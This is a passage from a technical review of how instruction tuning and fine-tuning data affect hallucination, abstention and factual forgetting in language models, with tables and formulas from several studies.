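| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes 2.5 | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon 7B | Falcon 7B Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

*Change from the base model's score, in points out of 100.*

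Faithfulness rose in five models and fell in two, while factuality rose in four and fell in three. Hong and colleagues write that the tuned models are more faithful than their base models, without mentioning the two exceptions, Vicuna and Zephyr. They suggest a trade-off in which a model follows its instructions more closely but doesn't become more accurate about the world. Mistral 7B Instruct closely fits that description, since it gained 4.6 points in faithfulness and lost 4.7 in factuality. Falcon 7B Instruct is the only other model that gained faithfulness and lost factuality. Three models improved on both scores, Zephyr got worse on both, and Vicuna lost faithfulness but gained factuality.

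The average gain is 1.5 points for faithfulness and 1.1 for factuality. Without Vicuna, the average for factuality would be a loss of about half a point. Seven models are too few to settle whether tuning usually helps, especially since three share one base model and two share another.

The three versions of Mistral 7B are more informative because they started from identical weights. Their faithfulness scores ended up nearly eight points apart, so the tuning data and method must matter a great deal. Zephyr also went through preference training, which makes it a poor guide to instruction tuning alone. Someone choosing an open model would do better to test the particular tuned version than to rely on generalizations about tuned models.

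A point on either scale is also hard to interpret because the averages combine different kinds of measurements. For summaries, the leaderboard uses ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary. A faithful summary in different words can therefore score lower than one that copies most of the reference but changes a name. For SQuAD 2.0 the leaderboard uses exact matches, and for several other tasks it uses the share of correct choices. The averages give each task the same weight, but scores on some tasks vary far more between models, so those tasks have more effect on how the models compare.

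Some of the nine faithfulness tasks directly test whether a model sticks to a supplied text. NQ-Swap, for example, replaces the correct answer in a passage with another name of the same kind, and a faithful model has to give the replacement even if it remembers the original. Other tasks are less direct, such as IFEval, which checks whether a model follows detailed instructions. A model could do that while inventing every fact in its reply. Hong and colleagues trace Mistral 7B Instruct's gain in faithfulness mainly to instruction following and summarisation, so the gain doesn't show that the model is better at sticking to a supplied document when it answers a question about it.

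The factuality score has a similar weakness. In three of its six tasks, the model answers questions from memory. In the other three, it only has to judge statements or choose between given answers, and the leaderboard's models were generally better at judging facts than at producing them. The question-answering tasks also give no credit for abstaining. If Mistral 7B Instruct had said "I don't know" where its base model guessed, its score would have fallen where the guess was right and otherwise stayed the same. Its 4.7-point drop, which came partly from question answering, could therefore reflect more false answers, more abstentions or both.

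These models all date from 2023, and the largest has 13 billion weights. The public scores from late 2026 can't update the comparison because they cover finished products without their base models. Newer results suggest that tuning still has uneven effects. Becker and colleagues raised the share of supported claims in Qwen 3 4B's biographies by changing only the training answers, while OpenAI's October update to GPT-6 Luna came with more factual errors. Both cases compare one tuned model with another, so it remains uncertain whether a current base model makes more unsupported claims than its tuned version, and by how much.

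### Tuned models and questions without an answer

An instruction-tuned model may be able to abstain but not do so until the prompt mentions the option. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three tuned models a passage and a question, and checked whether the models noticed when the passage contained no answer. The models were Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, from Google's Flan work, and Meta's OPT-IML. One prompt only asked for an answer. The other added a hint, which in most tests read, "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'."

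The table gives F1 scores, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ and $R$ are the abstention precision and abstention recall defined earlier. The last row gives the score of a system that abstains on every question.

| Model and prompt | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, no hint | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Flan-T5, hint | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Flan-UL2, no hint | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
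| Flan-UL2, hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| OPT-IML, no hint | 43.9 | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| OPT-IML, hint | 85.4 | 85.3 | 54.1 |
| Always abstaining | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

*Zero-shot results. The last row is computed from the number of questions in each test.*

The hint had a large effect, but some of the scores are less impressive than they look. About 69% of the Natural Questions items had no answer in the passage, so always abstaining would score only four points below Flan-T5's 85.6. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs, OPT-IML with the hint scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. The models did still answer questions. With the hint, Flan-T5 gave exactly the right answer to 56.3% of the answerable Natural Questions items, compared with 65.5% without it.

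Slobodkin and colleagues report an average loss of 7.1% on answerable questions. This appears to be a relative figure, meaning about one correct answer in fourteen was lost, because their detailed results imply an average drop of about five percentage points. The effect varied widely. OPT-IML lost 12.2 points on Natural Questions, while Flan-UL2 gained 1.2.

Whether the hint helps overall depends on how often users ask questions the passage can't answer. On Natural Questions, the published scores imply that Flan-T5 abstained on about 3% of the unanswerable questions without the hint and 81% with it. The hint therefore gained 78 points on unanswerable questions and lost nine on answerable ones. If a correct abstention counts as much as a correct answer, the hint raises the overall score once more than about one question in ten is unanswerable, and that threshold is lower if wrong answers are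 penalized.

The wording of the hint also mattered. The researchers tried three versions on a separate set of questions, and the one that told the model to reply "IDK" if it didn't know the answer gave the worst overall results for every model on every dataset. "IDK" may have been a less familiar response than "unanswerable". Longpre and colleagues list SQuAD 2.0 among the tasks in the Flan 2022 mixture, so Flan-T5 had probably been trained on questions of this kind. That would help to explain its score of 91.5 on SQuAD 2.0 with a hint. It also makes the 37.3 without a hint more striking, because the model still tended to answer unless the prompt mentioned the option of not answering.

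Another problem with using Natural Questions to test abstention is that some items labeled unanswerable may have answers. To create these items, the researchers paired a search query with the most similar paragraph in the article, excluding any that annotators had marked as containing the answer. If the chosen paragraph contains the answer anyway, a correct reply would count as a failure to abstain.

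Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether the models internally represented that an answer was missing. They trained a simple classifier on 800 examples to predict whether a question had an answer, using the numbers in each model's last layer as it produced the first token of its reply. Even with the prompt that gave no hint, the classifier's F1 score was between 75.5 and 90.4. The same method applied to the first layer, before the model had processed the passage, never scored above 48.4. The model therefore contained information about the missing answer when it began to invent one.

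A classifier can detect information that doesn't affect the model's reply, so the researchers removed the relevant pattern from Flan-UL2's last layer and ran the SQuAD 2.0 test again. The model's F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The removal also lowered exact matches on answerable questions from 87.1% to 82.0%, but the much larger effect on abstention suggests that the model uses this information.

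All three models were already instruction-tuned, and Slobodkin and colleagues didn't test their base versions. The habit of answering could therefore come from tuning data in which nearly every request has an answer, or from pre-training. Either way, a test without the hint will underestimate how well such a model can abstain, and a comparison with a newly tuned version should use the best prompt for each.

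## How fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts produces wrong answers

Tuning data can encourage a model to answer everything, and it can also damage what the model already knows. If the target answers contain facts that the base model never learned, learning those facts can make the model get other questions wrong, including ones it used to answer correctly. To measure this, researchers first have to establish which facts a model knows.

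### Grading what a model knows

Asking a base model a question once is a poor test of whether it knows the answer, because it may answer correctly after one set of worked examples and incorrectly after another. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) therefore put every question to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's greedy answer, which uses the most likely token at every step, and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers to assign each fact one of four grades.

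| Grade | Rule | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random draws are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

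*Shares of EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from the Wikidata database.*

The "unknown" label is an estimate, since the model might answer correctly on a 171st attempt. The estimate seems good, because even after tuning the model never got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

### More errors as the model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from none to all. They tuned the model on each set for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training.

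The model learned the known training facts much faster than the unknown ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and then declined. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

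Training sets with many unknown facts also contain fewer known ones, which could explain the lower scores. To check this, the researchers trained on the same sets without the unknown facts. When scores peaked, removing these facts had made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it helped, especially when the original set had contained more unknown facts. Unknown facts therefore did little harm until the model learned them.

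A linear equation fitted to all the runs describes the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. If the unknown facts make up half the set, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, though only for this one model.

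The model also got worse at kinds of question that weren't in the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for example, could make it worse at saying who founded a company. These losses were up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds of question it had trained on.

Stopping near the peak avoids most of this loss, but it may not always work, and it is harder when the training data mix many tasks that peak at different times. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly prevented this.

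A developer can instead remove the unknown facts from the training data, but keeping only the best-known facts can lower accuracy on less well-known ones. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, a model tuned only on highly known facts got 60.1% of the maybe-known test questions right, compared with 69.9% for a model tuned on maybe-known facts. The second model did almost as well as the first on the highly known questions. However, when Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned two models only on maybe-known facts in *Gradual Learning*, about 21% of the highly known facts in Qwen2-7B and 14% in LLaMA3-8B dropped to a lower grade. Some of those drops are noise, since the grades depend on random prompts and shift a little even when the same model is graded twice.

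### Old facts lost to new ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on openly available models and treated the errors as a form of forgetting. The two papers share an author, so the replication is not fully independent. The researchers mainly used a small version of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion weights. They tuned it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts of four kinds, such as the country a place is in, and tested it on other highly known facts held out of training.

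They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before tuning, so inventing a birthday for someone the model never knew about does not count.

During the first epoch or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points to 78.0%. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of training, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern, losing 11 to 12 points.

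Accuracy fell more on facts that a model had learned less firmly. On maybe-known facts, it fell by about 21 points in the small model and by 18 to 19 in the larger ones. Training only on highly known facts largely prevented this drop, but in the small model it reduced accuracy on weakly known facts from roughly 16% to below 5%. Training that included unknown facts left that accuracy at about 14%.

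### Freezing part of the model

Sometimes the developer wants to teach only a format or a tone, and any new facts in the training data are incidental. Kaplan and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning such facts by freezing some of its weights, or leaving them unchanged during tuning. Such models alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward layers to storing facts.

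| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

*Results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B at the end of training. LoRA trains a small set of added weights.*

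Updating only the attention layers kept held-out accuracy at 0.931, compared with 0.780 for full tuning, because the model learned almost none of the new facts. The method is therefore useless for teaching new facts. The model also learned the task slightly less well, answering correctly on 94.6% of the known facts in its training data, compared with 99.0% after full tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that the number of new facts a model learns determines how much it forgets, whichever weights are trained. Their figures broadly support this. When they updated one part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 24% of the new facts and its held-out accuracy was 88.3%, between the two extremes. But the relationship is less regular than they claim, because some updates that taught the model fewer new facts also left it with lower held-out accuracy. They also state in an appendix that updating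 all the attention weights is not enough to prevent forgetting, which contradicts their results. It is worth testing the effect of freezing layers in a larger model before relying on it.

### Self-distillation

A developer who does want to add facts needs another method. In self-distillation, an earlier copy of the model acts as a "teacher", and the training procedure penalises the model for moving away from the teacher's predictions. The total loss is

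$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda D(\theta).$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the usual loss for predicting the target answer, $D(\theta)$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. For an example with $T$ tokens, the penalty is

$$D(\theta)=\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t),\qquad p_t=\mathrm{softmax}(g_t/\tau),\quad q_t=\mathrm{softmax}(s_t/\tau).$$

At each token position $t$, the teacher and the model under training each give every possible next token a raw score. The softmax function turns the teacher's scores $g_t$ into probabilities $p$ and the model's scores $s_t$ into probabilities $q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum p\log(p/q)$, measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$. The formula averages this divergence over the token positions, and the training procedure averages that over a batch of examples.

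Suppose the teacher assigns Italy a probability of 0.9 and Greece 0.1, while the model has drifted to 0.6 and 0.4. With $\tau=1$, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)$, or about 0.23; it would be zero if the two distributions matched. Kaplan and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5, which exaggerates the difference between likely and unlikely tokens. The teacher's 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.99 and 0.01, so the penalty depends mostly on the most likely answers.

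They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then continued tuning the model on known and unknown facts together, with $\lambda=1$. It learned nearly as many new facts as with standard tuning, and its held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points for standard tuning. In the two larger models, accuracy with self-distillation ended 2 to 3 points below accuracy with training on known facts alone.

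The penalty applies only to questions in the training data. On the new facts it works against the task loss, because the teacher doesn't know the answers, yet the model still learned 93.4% of these facts. The protection carried over to held-out questions that neither the model nor the teacher saw during tuning. Methods that limit changes to the weights, instead of changes to the predictions, gave much less protection. The best of them, LoRA, left held-out accuracy at 83.4%.

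### A test on ordinary instructions

Real instruction data rarely consist of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction set from Stanford. They used another model to find examples containing facts and turn them into questions. They then tested the tuned models on 229 highly known questions they had set aside. A judge model also compared the tuned models' replies to 200 instructions with reference answers.

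| Training | Replies preferred | Held-out accuracy at the end | Fall from peak, in points | Change from own start, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | – | – |
| Standard tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 | −2.6 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 | +3.1 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 | +4.3 |

The falls of 7.4, 1.7 and 0.9 points are all measured from the same peak of 86.9%, which standard tuning reached after three epochs. Stopping standard tuning there would have preserved more facts than either remedy did at the end of training. Compared with the base model, standard tuning lost only 2.6 points, while both remedies gained.

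The differences are also small in absolute terms. A fall of 7.4 points is 17 of the 229 questions, and self-distillation finished 13 questions ahead of standard tuning. Its lead in preferred replies is within the variation between runs, since the same base model scored between 37.8% and 39.8% on three runs. The test suggests that both remedies can work on ordinary instructions, but it covered only one small model and one dataset.

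### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues describe three possible reasons why learning new facts causes errors. In the habit explanation, which they trace to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher John Schulman, training rewards an answer to every question, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. If this explanation is right, they expect any unknown facts to cause similar damage, whatever the names in them look like. In the capacity explanation, new facts displace old ones because the model has limited room, so the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. In the interference explanation, new facts disturb stored facts about similar things, so most of the damage should be confined to entities that resemble the new ones.

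To separate these, the researchers taught the model made-up locations and assigned each to a real country. Some had name-like labels built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena). Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the name-like labels lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points at any scale.

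A simple capacity limit doesn't easily explain this, because a million identifiers also use capacity. The habit explanation doesn't easily account for the forgetting either, since both versions rewarded the model equally for answering unknown questions. Mixed labels gave intermediate results. With 10,000 facts, the loss was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 for names with two pieces replaced, 7.2 for names with one piece replaced, and 10.3 for full name-like labels. Losses were larger for labels that were more similar to real cities in the untuned model's internal representations.

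A simplified model of memory shows how such interference could arise. It represents each subject $x$ by a list of numbers $k_x$, called its key, and each answer $y$ by another list, $u_y$. A single grid of numbers, $W$, stores the links between them, and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$. When training teaches the model that a new subject $x_j$ has the answer $a_j$, the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ changes by

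$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_{a_j}-\bar{u}_j\rangle\;\langle k_{x_j},k_{x_h}\rangle .$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If the keys of Bergadena and Milan overlap, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. The model gets Milan wrong once the score of Greece passes that of Italy, which happens sooner if the two scores were close to begin with. That would explain why fine-tuning harms maybe-known facts more than highly known ones.

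The model predicts that forgetting from many new facts grows with the sum of the squared overlaps. This prediction holds when the numbers of facts are equal but fails when they differ. The random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities in the last layer, so a million of them give a sum of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like labels caused more forgetting, even though their sum can't exceed 10,000 because similarity is at most 1. Raw similarity may be a poor measure of overlap if it includes features that all the labels share. The result of the label experiment doesn't depend on this formula, but the mechanism behind it is less certain.

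"Interference between similar entities" may partly be interference between similar spellings, since Bergadena has no meaning of its own. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Training on unknown facts lowered scores by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

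They also found that new facts weakened the model's attention to the person named in the question, and that putting known facts at the end of training restored most of the lost accuracy. But Zucchet and colleagues saw attention remain stable, and reproduced the forgetting in a network with no attention layers. Both findings could be true if changes in the feed-forward layers alter the input to later attention layers. That would fit the freezing results, where updating only the feed-forward layers caused almost all the forgetting.

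### Questions the model never knew

The test with random identifiers does not rule out the habit explanation for questions about facts the model never learned. All the held-out questions in the reported results covered facts it had at least partly learned before tuning. With a habit of always answering, the model could still give the right country for Milan, but it would also name a country for a place it had never encountered. The model could learn this habit equally well from Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee, and the test would not detect it. To detect it, the researchers would have to ask about unfamiliar places before and after tuning, allow the model to abstain, and count the invented answers.

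There is some evidence that the habit exists. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Katie Kang and colleagues, in which tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions were much like the responses given for unfamiliar examples in their training data. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the training answers their model didn't know with "I don't know", the model learned to decline about 40% of the test questions. Fine-tuning can't be the only source of invented answers, though. A tiny model trained by Zucchet and colleagues made overconfident predictions about unseen people as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, before any fine-tuning.

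Self-distillation may do nothing to stop made-up answers of this kind. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that has already been trained for an epoch to answer every question, so the penalty for diverging from the teacher keeps the tuned model close to one that always answers.

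## Matching training answers to what the model knows

Freezing layers and self-distillation change the training procedure but keep the same training answers. A developer can also edit the answers. Removing claims that the base model can't recall stops tuning from rewarding the model for asserting things it doesn't know. Replacing some answers with "I don't know" teaches abstention directly but can also cause over-abstention.

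### Deciding what to remove

If the training data consist of one-line facts, the developer can delete the ones the model doesn't know. Ordinary answers are harder to filter. In Open Assistant, a public collection of crowd-written conversations, the average answer relies on 18.5 claims, and discarding a whole answer because of one unknown claim would also discard the rest.

Becker and colleagues compared four ways of editing such answers, including two of their own. The table also includes NOVA, a filtering method that Shuzheng Si and colleagues published in 2025.

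| Method | Change to the training data | Test of what the base model knows |
|---|---|---|
| NOVA | Drop unfamiliar examples | Ten sampled answers agree with each other and with the training answer |
| FLAME | Replace human answers to factual requests with the base model's own | None; anything the model writes counts as known |
| UNIT-cut | Delete single claims from human answers | The model gives the claim a high enough probability in context |
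| Evidence Rewrite | Build a new answer from the base model's own claims | The model wrote the claim and Wikipedia supports it |
| Recall Rewrite | Delete single claims from human answers | The model recalls the claim when questioned about it |

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) took the idea for *FLAME* from a small experiment. They had the base model Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved documents. Its FActScore was 55.4 with documents and 39.1 from memory. They then tuned the model on each kind of text. Tuning on the more accurate, document-based biographies gave a model that scored 35.7, while tuning on the ones written from memory gave 37.9. The gap is small for a test of 183 people, but the more accurate training text should have produced the higher score.

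They then tuned the much larger Llama 2 70B on Open Assistant, using the model's own answers for factual requests and human answers for everything else. False claims per biography fell to 19.5, from 26.8 with human answers throughout, and true claims fell from 21.1 to 19.9. The method's weakness is that a base model's own answers also contain invented claims, which tuning may reinforce. Evidence Rewrite tries to fix this by checking each claim against Wikipedia. It first has the base model expand its answer, because deleting claims shortens the text.

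### One answer through Recall Rewrite

Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer. For example, when an Open Assistant user asked what dark matter is, the human answer was that it is a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field and makes up about 85% of the matter in the known universe.

1. **Split.** A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, breaks the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no special knowledge, such as opinions. It also lists knowledge that an answer uses without stating it, like the syllable pattern of a haiku. The dark matter answer depends on eight claims that need knowledge.
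2. **Question.** For each of these claims, GPT-5 mini writes five questions that shouldn't give the answer away. One asks what percentage of the matter in the known universe is dark matter.
3. **Sample.** The base model, here Qwen 3 4B, answers each question twice with some randomness, which makes ten replies per claim. On the 85% claim, all ten replies were 27%. That is the share of dark matter in the universe's total mass and energy, so Qwen had the right number for a different question.
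4. **Apply the rule.** GPT-5 mini marks each reply as stating the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Let $E$ be the number of questions with at least one reply that states the claim, and $D$ the number with at least one reply that contradicts it. The claim counts as known if

$$E\geq 2 \quad\text{and}\quad D\leq 2 .$$

The 85% claim has $E=0$ and $D=5$, so it counts as unknown. The other seven pass easily.

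5. **Rewrite.** GPT-5 mini removes the unknown claim with as few other changes as possible. Here the second sentence goes and the first stays. If too little remains to answer the question, the whole answer becomes "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

The deleted claim was true. The procedure tests recall, not accuracy, so it would also keep a false claim if the human writer and the base model shared the same misconception.

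The rule requires two successful questions in case the wording of one reveals the answer. It allows two contradictions because a vague question can have several right answers. These precautions don't always work. Another answer in the collection said that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. Qwen gave the right year in nine of its ten replies, but on three questions one reply named the wrong city, so $D$ was 3 and the claim was rejected. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, was kept because its questions mentioned Kraków.

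Across the collection, the procedure classed 79.4% of the claims that needed knowledge as known and removed 8,199. Almost a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting reply, so some probably failed because the questions were poor or the marking was strict. The median rewritten answer kept 97% of its length, and 302 of the 3,467 answers that went through the procedure became refusals.

### What the edits gained and lost

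Becker and colleagues tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the 3,468 examples, using the same settings. They tested the resulting models on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, whose questions cover 500 people, places, products and other things, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page.

| Training answers | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Supported claims in biographies | Unsupported claims in biographies |
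|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (standard tuning) | 2 | 76.6% | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 9,800 |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 81.2% | 3 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 80.1% | 6 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 84.2% | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 2,000 |

*Last column computed from the two before it and rounded.*

The last column follows from the published figures. The 5,061 supported claims are 36.0% of a total of about 14,060, which leaves about 9,000 unsupported. For Recall Rewrite, the 2,561 supported claims are 56.2% of about 4,560, which leaves about 2,000 unsupported. The method therefore removed about 7,000 unsupported claims from the biographies, along with 2,500 supported ones.

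Most of that reduction, about 5,100 of the 7,000 unsupported claims, came from the Recall Rewrite model refusing to write about some people. Both models wrote biographies of 248 people. On those, standard tuning averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, and Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 and 8.0. The share of true claims rose from about 49% to 56%, a gain of roughly 8 points, compared with 20 in the table. The rest of the table's gain came from Recall Rewrite skipping the hardest people. For example, it declined to write about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the standard model described as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. Only one of the standard model's 22 claims about her was true.

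The trade-off looks worse on WildHalu, where Recall Rewrite removed about 1,300 unsupported claims but lost 1,900 supported ones. The Recall Rewrite model refused to describe Lovenox, a common blood thinner, although the standard model had made 21 claims about the drug, all of them true. In other cases, standard tuning had obscured knowledge the model already had. The standard model called Monocle3 a brain implant, while the Recall Rewrite model correctly described it as software for analysing RNA data.

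UNIT-cut's rank in the table understates its performance. It removed about 2,900 unsupported claims from the biographies and lost only 18 supported ones, and on WildHalu it slightly increased the number of supported claims. Moving from UNIT-cut to Recall Rewrite on WildHalu loses 2.7 supported claims for every unsupported one avoided, which is worthwhile only if an unsupported claim does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a supported one does good. On biographies the ratio is only 0.6. UNIT-cut may well be the better choice for a general assistant, although Becker and colleagues stress Recall Rewrite's higher share of supported claims.

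FLAME did no better than standard tuning in this comparison, unlike in the original experiments. Qwen 3 4B is far smaller than Llama 2 70B, so its own answers probably contain more made-up claims. Evidence Rewrite's results fit that explanation. Even without the step that lengthens the answers, it reached 37.8% on biographies, about four points above FLAME, mainly by filtering out claims that Wikipedia didn't support.

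### Known claims and refusals

The methods differ in wording, length and number of refusals as well as in what they remove, so this comparison can't show that unknown claims cause the errors. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a second test that varied only the share of known claims. They made three versions of a set of 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, in which all, half or none of the claims that needed knowledge were known to Qwen.

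When the training answers contained only claims the model knew, 51.8% of the claims in the tuned model's biographies were supported. That fell to 39.5% when half the training claims were known and 39.1% when none were. On WildHalu, the corresponding figures were 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%. These results support the idea that training on unknown claims does harm, but the harm didn't increase steadily with their share, since a half-and-half mixture was about as bad as unknown claims alone. The answers also got shorter as the share of known claims fell, and the test didn't control for length.

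All three training sets in this test contained the same 302 refusals, but the tuned models refused 214, 13 and 4 of the biographies. Examples of refusing evidently do little to make a model refuse when the other examples show it answering beyond its knowledge. But when Becker and colleagues kept the usual filter and cut the training refusals from 302 to 100, refusals on biographies fell from 252 to 66, and the share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. That share is slightly lower than UNIT-cut's, and the number of supported claims is about 40% lower. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage therefore depends on combining known claims with plenty of refusals.

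Even the model trained only on unknown claims did slightly better than standard tuning, which scored 36.0% on biographies and 76.6% on WildHalu. The shorter answers, or the few refusals, may have helped by themselves. These results all come from single training runs on one small model, so a difference of two or three points means little.

### Masking risky words

Deleting claims can damage an answer. In one case, GPT-5 mini removed every mention of a song's title and singer, leaving a question about "the song" that no longer made sense. In another, it rewrote working code in response to an unknown claim about the Rust programming language. A developer can avoid this by leaving the text unchanged and excluding the risky words from the loss. The model still reads those words as context but isn't trained to predict them.

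Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, combine this masking with a penalty for being too sure of a risky word. They give each sentence in a training answer a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1, based on how weakly supported it is. A sentence that relies on an earlier, riskier one takes over the higher score. The training loss is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda L_{\text{comp}},\qquad L_{\text{comp}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \alpha_t\bigl(-\log(1-p_t)\bigr).$$

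$L$ is the usual loss, $N$ is the number of tokens in factual passages, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the target token at position $t$. The penalty's weight $\alpha_t$ equals the risk score where the penalty applies and zero elsewhere. As $p_t$ rises, the usual loss falls and the penalty grows. The unweighted penalty is 0.69 when $p_t$ is 0.5 and 2.30 when $p_t$ is 0.9. Any probability the target token loses goes to the other tokens, in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

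The penalty applies only if the target is the model's top choice and would still be its top choice after its probability was multiplied by $1-r$. This keeps training from pushing the model towards a different sentence. But when the risk $r$ is at its maximum of 1, the target's probability would drop to zero and the condition always fails. The penalty therefore never applies to the sentences with the highest risk, which are handled only by the masking.

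PRISM modestly outperformed standard tuning on an average of three factual tests, by 0.5 points on Qwen 3 4B, 2.8 on Qwen 3 8B and 1.4 on Llama 3.1 8B. The half-point gain on the 4B model could easily be noise. On that model, masking without the penalty scored 0.2 points below standard tuning, and two of the four penalty strengths that Xu and colleagues tried also scored below it. All three tests supply documents with the question, so they measure how well a model answers from those documents and give little evidence about how often it invents answers from memory. The risk scores rate the training text and don't measure what a particular base model can recall.

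### Over-abstention after refusal training

Recall Rewrite made Qwen better at recognising questions with no answer, but the model also declined more questions that do have one. Becker and colleagues balanced each of UnknownBench's three question sets so that half the questions were answerable. On the hardest set, where the unanswerable questions replace ordinary nouns with invented things, the tuned model declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after standard tuning. The published precision figures imply that it also declined about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. Refusals of answerable questions roughly doubled on the other two sets as well, though the model would have got some of those questions wrong anyway.

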